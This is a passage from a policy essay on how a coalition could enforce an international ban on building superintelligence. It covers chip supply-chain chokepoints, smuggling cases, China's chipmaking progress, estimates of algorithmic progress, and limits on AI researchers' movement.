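| Other tools and chemicals | four American and Japanese firms for most tools; Japan for about 90% of light-sensitive chemicals | 5–15 years | United States, Japan |
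| Fabrication | TSMC, almost all leading AI processors | 5–10 years with foreign tools | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (over half in 2025), Samsung, Micron | 5–10 years | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC, the large majority | 2–5 years | Taiwan, United States |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Super Micro and others | about a year | Taiwan, United States, countries of transit |

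The replacement times are rough judgements for a rich country with an electronics industry, based mostly on how long China has taken. They assume the country can still buy what it needs for the other steps. A state that lost access to every step at once would take longer, because a new memory factory needs many of the same American and Japanese tools as a processor factory. The United States appears in every row because its export rules apply to foreign goods made with American technology.

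*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls sales of nuclear-related goods. Each dual-use good on its list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chain have one to three. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which countries could import the best chips only if they met international safeguards on frontier AI.

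Having so few suppliers also makes a coalition dependent on each of them. If the Dutch or Taiwanese government refused to cooperate, the embargo would have a very large gap, and the coalition could not make up for it by restricting another supplier. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, the UAE and Qatar, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, VOA (2026) reported. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed.

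### If China joins

The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies were all in the coalition, it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That seems likely to hold for many years. Russia's first home-built lithography machine, announced in 2024, prints features of 350 nanometres, roughly the standard of the mid-1990s. India's first large chip factory, a joint project with a Taiwanese company, is meant to make 28-nanometre chips, the leading technology in about 2011.

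Chinese membership would also close the largest market for smuggled chips and stop Huawei from supplying holdouts. Members could then use China's control over raw materials as leverage. China refines nearly all of the world's gallium and about nine-tenths of its rare earths, both of which the electronics industry needs. The MIRI team lists restrictions on such inputs among the penalties for non-parties.

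If China stayed outside the coalition, it could withhold materials that the coalition's chipmakers need. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, including some aimed at foreign chipmakers, and suspended them within weeks as part of a truce with Washington. A coalition of chip suppliers would need its own sources of these materials before it could embargo China for long.

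### If China stays out

China is trying to copy every step of the chip supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so the 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 23 million.

Memory is the main constraint on China's production of AI chips. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Domestic HBM, mostly from CXMT, is enough for only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million chips. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory instead. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's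 output. On optimistic assumptions about new memory factories, it might make 12–18 million in 2030.

A coalition that wants to keep every outside project small has to worry about the absolute number of chips rather than these comparisons with Nvidia, which matter a great deal in a commercial race. The imagined holdout described earlier had 20,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's 2026 output is 44 times that, so China could equip such a country with little more than a week's production. Chinese companies already want more chips than Huawei can make, so Beijing would probably not do this for money, but it might for a close ally.

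The processors come mostly from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and repeats the printing step several times to get finer patterns. This is slower and ruins more chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ widely. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put China's monthly output of advanced wafers below 20,000 in February, with a goal of 100,000 in one to two years. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had conservatively estimated that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 by the end of 2025. The difference may not matter much yet, since more processors are of little use without more memory.

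SMIC's factories still depend heavily on foreign tools, which a coalition without China could withhold. The research firm Bernstein expects Chinese toolmakers to supply 28% of their home market in 2026 and 52% in 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China began producing its own advanced DUV machines for limited commercial use in July 2026. If those machines prove reliable, the coalition will lose much of its power to slow SMIC down.

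China will take longer to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The team has salvaged parts from older machines and bought others through middlemen, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, and is struggling to make mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

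In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, while commercial machines need about 500. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that one of ASML's suppliers had reached 11 watts by 2012. ASML was using 250-watt sources in mass production six years later, so the same pace would put a Chinese source in factories around 2032. This comparison is loose. Langdao seems to measure its light before the mirrors absorb much of it, which makes its figure look higher. However, its engineers know that the method works, which ASML's engineers did not know at that stage. Experts interviewed by The Korea Herald doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade.

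Chinese AI chips will therefore probably remain inferior until at least the early 2030s. That would help a coalition without China stay ahead, but it would not keep a determined Chinese project, or one that China supplied, below the limits in MIRI's draft.

### What American controls have achieved

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. A year later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. It thought the number should ideally be in the tens or hundreds, well below what a single AI laboratory needs.

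The forecast was too low. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The range is wide because the estimate extrapolates from known cases, and nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. At the median estimate, smuggled chips provided about a tenth of the computing power China acquired that year for AI training.

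Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's central figure, given earlier, is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI has also counted specific allegations of diverted or missing chips, totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these have not been proven in court, and some smuggling has surely never led to an allegation, so the true total could be higher or lower than that. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

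Even so, the controls have deprived China of many chips. Before Washington tightened them in 2023, China and other restricted countries accounted for a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, five times what Huawei will make. But the United States has not applied the controls consistently. In 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China its previous-generation H200 chips.

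Court cases show how the smuggling works. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In one case, people connected with the server maker Super Micro allegedly sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Bangkok and sent them on to China. They allegedly used a hair dryer to peel serial-number stickers off the real servers and put them on dummies to fool inspectors. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that officials thought Nvidia should have been suspicious because the Bangkok company didn't have the data-centre space for so many servers, but that Nvidia disagreed.

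In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over a scheme involving 130 servers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) called this the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports.

The alleged Bangkok scheme is the most worrying case for a ban. At 2025 prices, $2.5 billion would buy about four times as many chips as the imagined holdout had. A leak of that size barely changes the balance between the American and Chinese AI industries, but it could be enough for a dangerous project in a small country.

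A coalition would have some advantages that American officials lacked. China's smugglers could hide their purchases in a huge legal trade through Southeast Asia, where most buyers could import chips without a licence. MIRI's draft would require tracking chips from the factory to monitored sites. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, recording each change of owner and auditing chips at random. A random audit would have exposed the dummies if it had required a response from the chip itself instead of a look at its sticker. But inspectors would still have to do these audits in every country that holds chips, including countries where officials take bribes.

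### The Cold War embargo

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated a similar embargo through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members, 17 by the end, kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so each member enforced the lists under its own laws. Any member could veto an exception.

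CoCom probably helped to keep the Soviet Union behind in computing. Soviet engineers copied IBM's machines, and Soviet spies stole Western designs, but by the 1980s most estimates put the country five to ten years behind. The Soviet economy was bad at making complicated things in quantity, so the country might have fallen behind even without the embargo.

The allies argued constantly over trade. At first they embargoed more goods to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions on China in 1957 because it wanted the Chinese market, and most of the others followed. A superintelligence coalition could face the same problem if ASML or Nvidia lost a large customer and its government wasn't convinced that superintelligence was dangerous.

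CoCom's most famous failure involved only a few machines. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines and the computers to control them, which Western officials said helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. Small leaks of chipmaking equipment could be similarly damaging. One stolen EUV machine, or a few engineers who know how to build one, could shorten the delay an embargo causes by years. A single stolen server would make little difference, because an AI project needs thousands of chips.

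### Chips already abroad

An embargo would not remove chips that a state already has, and the Gulf states are buying them quickly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42 in the UAE and the same number to Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each GB300 counts as more than two H100-equivalents, so either sale, at its full size, would be over three times the imagined holdout's stock. The UAE and American companies also plan a five-gigawatt complex of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would hold far more chips.

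American companies will run many of these chips and could lock out local users if Washington told them to, but they couldn't stop the host government from sending soldiers to seize the building. Local engineers might struggle to get the machines working without the owners' passwords and software, but a rich government could hire people who knew how.

Delay quickly makes this problem worse. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 exceeds the worldwide total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents given in Stanford's 2026 index. If countries other than the United States, China and the EU members keep their 5–10% share, they will gain another one to two million from a single year's production. A coalition could not take back chips it had already sold, so it would need to persuade their owners to join.

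Such stocks would shrink as chips wore out. Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024 gives some evidence of how fast. Faulty processors and memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year, and at that rate half of an unreplaced stock would be gone after seven years. The stock might well last longer, because some faults can be repaired and a holdout could run its chips more gently than Meta did. But old chips may fail more often than new ones.

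Obsolescence would probably help the coalition less than the MIRI team suggests. Companies replace working AI chips because newer ones do more for the same electricity and their competitors will have them. A government that wants superintelligence for its army has less reason to care about the electricity bill, and its old chips can still do the same calculations as when they were new.

Withholding spare parts would give more leverage, but it would affect chip factories more than data centres. A data centre needs new fans, power supplies, cables and network switches, which many companies make, and its staff can strip broken servers for parts. An EUV machine needs specialised parts and regular visits from ASML's engineers. Service and upgrades brought in more than a fifth of ASML's revenue in 2024. If a holdout already had an advanced chip factory, the factory's output would probably fall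 long before the country's data centres stopped working. But almost no states have such a factory apart from the ban's likely founders and their allies.

### Cutting off rented chips and models

A coalition can avoid creating new stocks of chips abroad by renting out computing power from data centres inside member states instead of selling chips. If a customer's government leaves the ban, the data centre's operator can close the account the same day.

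American export controls long covered shipments of chips but not remote access to them. Singapore-based Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald. American authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling but had announced no charges by mid-November 2026.

On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department brought in a rule to close the gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies from China, Russia, Iran or other restricted countries. The threshold for significant computing power is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also joined a list of about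 40 countries that need licences to import such chips at all, although American companies' data centres there are mostly exempt.

The rule also covers some chips that have already left the United States. If a foreign data centre starts serving restricted customers, it needs permission even for hardware it installed earlier, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. This gives Washington some influence over chips already abroad, because most owners will want to buy more later, but it would give none over a state that had already bought all it needed.

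A ban would need a much lower limit. In about two weeks at full capacity, 750 H100s could complete the largest training run that MIRI's draft allows, and the draft requires monitoring for anything above 16 H100s. A customer could also split its work between several providers. The American rule adds up the chips in linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but that would not necessarily catch small accounts with unrelated companies. To find those accounts, members would have to compare cloud companies' customer records, which the companies usually keep secret.

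Governments could also restrict a holdout's access to AI models. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models from foreign users, which didn't require intercepting shipments or waiting for hardware to wear out. Similar restrictions could quickly deprive a holdout's companies, universities and ministries of tools they depend on, and could slow a superintelligence project that uses foreign models to write its code.

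That suspension was too brief to show what a long one would do, but it gave other governments a reason to want their own models, as the Indian reaction described earlier shows. Some already have an alternative in DeepSeek's V4, which was released in April 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own computers. A coalition could forbid new releases of this kind, but it could not recall the copies people already have.

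## How long a chip embargo would hold

A holdout that can no longer buy chips still has its old ones, and better training methods let it do more with them each year. An embargo can therefore only delay it. The length of the delay depends on the size of the holdout's stock, which a coalition could estimate. It also depends on how much computation superintelligence needs, which nobody knows, and on how fast training methods improve, for which estimates differ by a factor of more than ten.

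### What a given stock can train

The length of a training run is the total computation divided by the speed of the chips:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is below 100% because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. An H100's top speed is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 16-bit arithmetic but twice as fast. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. They use this to calculate the times given earlier for 16 H100s, about a week (7.3 days) for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24.

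A holdout with 10,000 H100-equivalents, half the stock of the one imagined earlier, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. It would need about 1.6 years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is roughly the largest published estimate of training compute for any model released by the end of 2025 (xAI's Grok 4).

A patient government with 10,000 chips could match the largest training runs of 2025 without better training methods. It would need skilled engineers and some luck, because real runs often use less than half of their chips' computing capacity and a failed attempt could waste months.

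### How training limits lose their force

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. It usually includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. At the rate given earlier, 3× a year, a capability that takes 16 chips two years to reach would take the same chips about 27 days three years later.

To stay equally strict, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink just as fast. After three years, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 0.6 of one. At 6× a year, it would have to fall to less than a tenth of one, which is slower than many gaming computers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) predicts that limits on computation will become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model.

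If training algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, it would take about six years before 16 H100s running for a year could match a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 6× a year, it would take about four. The chips would then only have caught up with the training runs of 2025, none of which produced superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues allow for this erosion by letting the head of the agreement's technical body lower the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that monitoring has to start broad or keep expanding. But a lower limit restrains only states that accept inspectors. With a holdout, it only reduces the number of chips that would worry the coalition.

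### Why the estimates disagree

The 3× figure comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with two other estimates, including a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and finds that all three imply that the required computation halves every six to eight months.

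Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and others, arrives at 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×. Its main method assumes that

capability = k × log(computation) + b

where k is the benefit of extra computation and b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k by comparing models that Meta had trained at different sizes with similar methods, then used it to work out how b had risen across the industry.

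Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from only 12 models. A yearly rise in b is equivalent to multiplying computation by e^(rise in b ÷ k). For the same yearly rise in b, halving k squares this multiplier, so 6× becomes 36×.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on an index of AI capability, he found the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them, then measured how fast the computation needed fell. The median across the scores was 16× a year, and an average weighted towards the better-documented scores was about 60×.

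A critic in the comments called the method unreliable because one score implied a fall of about 30,000× a year and another only 2×. They suspected that a couple of inefficient models had inflated the result. Scher reran the analysis without those models and got an average of 44× and the same median. His overall estimate for the next year was 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2× and 200×. The critic then forecast a fall of about 13× for one level of capability, which is fairly close to Scher's estimate.

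These rates give implausible results when extended over several years. After three years, the two-year run on 16 chips would take about four hours at 16× a year, and about five minutes at 60×. Scher's data covers only 2023 to 2025, and he does not claim that such rates would last.

Much of the gap between 3× and 60× comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Scher included gains from post-training, the later stages of training in which a model learns to follow instructions or reason through problems. He also included models that had learned from the output of stronger ones, which the Epoch study left out of its main estimate. Newer models may also do better because their developers trained them for the tests, or because they use more computation on each answer, which Scher did not count.

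He was measuring catch-up, which is how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less computation. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because the leader has already shown that the capability is possible, and its model can supply training data. For example, Alibaba released a small Qwen3 model about seven and a half months after a larger Qwen2.5 model and beat it with about a tenth of the computation. At that rate, the computation needed would fall about 40-fold in a year.

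Anson Ho, who reviewed the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses that the true rate is about 10×, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2× and 50×. He adds that his answer might change from one day to the next.

I expect catch-up rates to apply to a holdout only up to the frontier at the time of the ban. Beyond that point, if the parties had really stopped, the holdout would have no leader to copy and would have to make its own discoveries.

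### What a holdout could discover alone

MIRI's draft would forbid parties to fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Approved training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an official list. A holdout could still read everything published before the ban, but it would get few new ideas from the world's largest laboratories. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that a state with few chips might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage through better algorithms, but expects this to take many years.

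*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, provides some evidence for that view. Earlier work had estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. The paper tested well-known innovations on small models, where they accounted for less than 10× of that gain, and estimated that untested innovations would add less than another 10×.

Their proposed explanation is that the most important innovations help large models far more than small ones. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When they extended the trend to 10^23 FLOP, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88% of the total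 gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress in methods came from using a few discoveries at ever larger scale. The computation used for notable models grew about fourfold each year. A holdout under embargo could not increase its computation that fast, so its methods would probably improve more slowly than the historical rate. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at only about 1.6× a year when model size and the amount of data stay the same.

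Finding new methods may also require large experiments. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. With 10,000 chips, one experiment of 10^25 FLOP takes about 12 days. The holdout could run about 30 of these a year if it used its chips for nothing else.

I would not rely too heavily on this evidence. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 assumes that the trend continues over a further hundred-thousandfold increase. The experiments did not test post-training, and the figure for the effect of better data came from earlier studies. Ho, writing in February 2026, also points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data is the more likely reason. A rich holdout could pay experts to write good training material,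 although the coalition could stop its own companies from selling such material to the holdout.

A state with 10,000 chips is also much less constrained than experiments on small models might suggest. It can train at 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, so it would already have the gains that appear only at large scale. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, though it had thousands more for experiments and could learn from other laboratories' published work.

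Even if progress were slow on average, it could come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by 7.2×, about two years' progress at the usual rate. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 analysis that found reasoning models brought as big an improvement on some tests. If a holdout made such a discovery in secret, the coalition's estimate of the time remaining could be years too long.

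### What a holdout would start with

A holdout would start close to the frontier even if it had never trained a large model, because it could use open-weight models, and the coalition could not recall existing copies. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about a year in 2024 and about three months in late 2025. The lag in 2026 was probably between those figures, depending on the test.

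How much time a holdout saves by using an existing model instead of training its own depends on how many chips it has. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's training run would take six years with 16 H100s but only three and a half days with 10,000. A state with 10,000 chips would benefit more from using the model for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. In an early example, the smaller model kept 97% of the larger one's capabilities and took 3% as much computation to train.

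Distillation mostly reproduces what the teacher model can already do. Ho notes that it makes existing capabilities cheaper without giving developers access to higher ones. Distillation should therefore bring a holdout up to the frontier quickly but help it much less after that.

The holdout could also improve an open-weight model through further training. With 10,000 chips, it could pass the draft's 10^23 FLOP cap on such training in under three hours. A survey Ho cites found that individual improvements made after pre-training usually helped as much as using 5 to 30 times more training computation would.

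Another way to get more from a finished model is to let it work longer on each problem, as reasoning models do. Their capability therefore depends partly on the computation available when people use them. An embargo on new chips would limit this too, but less tightly, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could just about run one of these models. At sixteen chips per copy, ten thousand chips could run about 600 copies.

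Barnett warns that if running a model with extra computation could make it dangerous, the coalition might have to monitor how models are run as well as how they are trained. That would be much harder, though he thinks dangerous amounts of this computation might still require large clusters. The problem would be worse if copies of the model could do AI research. Better ways of spreading one training run over many sites would also help a holdout, because it could combine stocks of chips that were each too small to attract attention.

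### How many years an embargo buys

The table below is illustrative. It assumes a holdout with 10,000 H100-equivalents that gains and loses no chips, runs them at 50% utilisation and never spends more than a year on one training run. In a year they perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If superintelligence would take N FLOP with the methods available when the embargo begins, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the holdout has to wait

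log(N ÷ 3.1 × 10^26) ÷ log(g)

years before it can start a successful run. The values of N are guesses, and no amount of computation might be enough with current methods.

| FLOP needed at the start of the embargo | Years at 1.6× a year | Years at 3× | Years at 6× | Years at 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10^28 | 7.4 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10^30 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

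The last column is probably too pessimistic, because 20× is a rate for catching up with existing models, and there would be no superintelligence to copy. The first column may be too optimistic if the holdout can keep improving its training data.

If the holdout's research progressed at 3× a year, a stock of chips ten times larger would let the run start about two years earlier. Losing half the stock to wear would delay it by less than eight months. Slowing research would help the coalition much more. If superintelligence needed 10^28 FLOP, cutting the holdout's progress from 3× to 1.6× a year would add more than four years. To gain the same time by removing chips, the coalition would have to reduce the stock from 10,000 to about 100.

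## Restricting the movement of AI researchers

Under the previous section's illustrative figures, slowing a holdout's research progress from 3× to 1.6× a year would delay the holdout about as much as taking away 99% of its chips. A holdout could speed up its research most quickly by hiring people from the laboratories the ban had shut.

A ban would make those people easier to hire, because they would lose the work they do best and probably much of the value of their shares. A holdout could offer them the same work at whatever salary it could afford. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At that price, 20 people would cost $2 billion, about three times as much as the imagined holdout's 20,000 chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that even a few recruits would make a project disproportionately more capable.

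### How many people matter

Scher and colleagues estimated the number of leading researchers by counting the names on companies' papers and announcements. OpenAI credited 470 people with GPT-5, Google credited 1,135 with Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek's V3 paper has 199 authors. Six such lists add up to 2,708 names. Some companies publish no list, so the estimate for technical staff at all the top companies is higher, at about 5,000. That estimate dates from 2025, and the companies have kept hiring.

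A much smaller group probably matters most. David Luan, then head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab, guessed in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the huge computing budget of a frontier model. This is one executive's opinion, but hiring such people was part of his job.

Even in a group that small, it would be hard to prevent every defection. If each of the 150 independently had a 1% chance of accepting a holdout's offer, the chance that at least one would accept would be 78%. If the coalition could cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance would fall to 14%. One recruit could not build a frontier model alone, but could tell a team of competent engineers which of their plans would fail.

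Holdouts also have engineers of their own. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. A country with good universities can do a lot without researchers from abroad, so restrictions on movement would slow small or poor holdouts most.

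### What the MIRI draft would require

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training over unmonitored sites. Research on a particular use, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Parties may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues made this list long to cover projects split across countries, such as a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third.

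The MIRI Technical Governance Team says that these duties "travel with people and organizations", so that someone who moved to a holdout to do banned research would risk arrest. But the article itself only requires each party to prevent prohibited research within its jurisdiction, so a government would need its own law to punish a citizen who had already left. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might also explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

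Article IX lists ways to check that researchers have stopped doing restricted work. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do this work, with each person's own government watching for misconduct. The officials could also track where those people work, and place auditors in organisations whose permitted research closely resembles banned research. Each country would also need a secure way for scientists to report forbidden discoveries made by accident.

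Some of this would be awkward, since a former Anthropic engineer might well refuse to discuss her old job with a Chinese official, and the US government might back her. Tracking employment would cause less friction and could still give early warning. If a dozen people who had led large training runs moved to the same foreign city, the coalition would have good reason to suspect a banned project there, even though its inspectors could not enter the country.

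The draft's offer of asylum to people who expose banned projects has an American precedent. A 1949 law lets the CIA bring up to 100 defectors and their families into the country each year. The draft offers informants no money, because a reward might look like paying people to betray their countries.

The articles also provide no money for researchers who lose their jobs. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would add funded positions in safer research, partly because a holdout would then have to offer researchers more to recruit them.

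### Laws that already reach people

If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, US law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, and the company may need a licence. Scher and colleagues suggest this "deemed export" rule as one basis for restricting AI research. The rule would need a lot of work first, because it exempts published research and covers only technology on the government's control lists, which include few methods of training AI. In November 2026 the US government removed a control on the weights of the most advanced models, having already said it would not enforce it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

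A US rule issued in October 2022 went further by restricting what Americans may do abroad. It requires US citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even if no American technology is involved. Within days, American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from the Chinese memory company YMTC, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of Chinese chip companies, and they had to choose between their jobs and their legal standing in the United States. Several resigned, but Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, later gave up his American citizenship instead.

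China's chip industry kept advancing without them. Less than a year after the rule appeared, SMIC was making a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's phones. One of SMIC's two chief executives, Liang Mong Song, had been a leading engineer at TSMC. He is Taiwanese, so the American rule did not apply to him. A ban with many members would leave fewer such gaps, because each member could restrict its own citizens.

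The United States has also punished people for unlicensed work abroad. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Americans need permission to help produce nuclear material in other countries. In 2017 a court sentenced Allen Ho, an engineer, to two years in prison for recruiting American experts to help a Chinese nuclear company. Three former American intelligence and military employees received a much lighter penalty in 2021, after admitting that they had provided hacking services to the United Arab Emirates without a licence. They avoided prison by paying $1.7 million between them, which a rich government that wanted their skills could easily have covered. Congress then barred some intelligence staff from working for foreign governments for 30 months after leaving their jobs.

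In 2006 the UN Security Council called on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that could help Iran's sensitive nuclear work. The measure lapsed in 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran. Western governments say it came back into force in September 2025, but Russia and China dispute this. A binding 2016 resolution on North Korea lists the forbidden subjects, including nuclear engineering and "advanced computer simulation". It applies to teaching by a state's citizens abroad as well as teaching on its territory, so a French professor may not give such a course in Pyongyang.

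These resolutions are the closest existing model for the draft's ban on teaching. But states did not always notice what they were teaching. UN investigators reported in 2016 that a space science centre in India had been training North Koreans for years. A holdout with a permanent seat on the Security Council could also veto any similar resolution on AI.

### China's exit controls

China already limits where some of its AI researchers can go. In March 2025, it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval for any trip abroad. The story relied on unnamed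 sources, and Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify it. By September, some executives' spouses and children needed approval too, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, which also cited unnamed sources.

China's published rules are narrower. Since 15 September 2026, they have let ministries stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology-export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. In Sinocism's translation, the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) sets no maximum length for such a ban and lets officials keep it from the person concerned when telling them could affect national security. People generally learn of a ban only when they apply for documents or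 try to leave, according to Capital FM's *China tightens travel restrictions for citizens*.

In a Chinese law firm's analysis, Song and Guan (2026) conclude that the regulation requires an actual violation, so nobody can lose the right to travel just because of their job or employer. Yet the approvals Bloomberg described depend on a person's job or employer. If both accounts are right, the approvals must rest on some other power or on private pressure.

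Separate rules, in force since July, restrict sending technical staff abroad or giving technical guidance across borders where the technology is a prohibited export. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, treats all of this as a sign that Beijing now manages leading researchers like other strategic assets.

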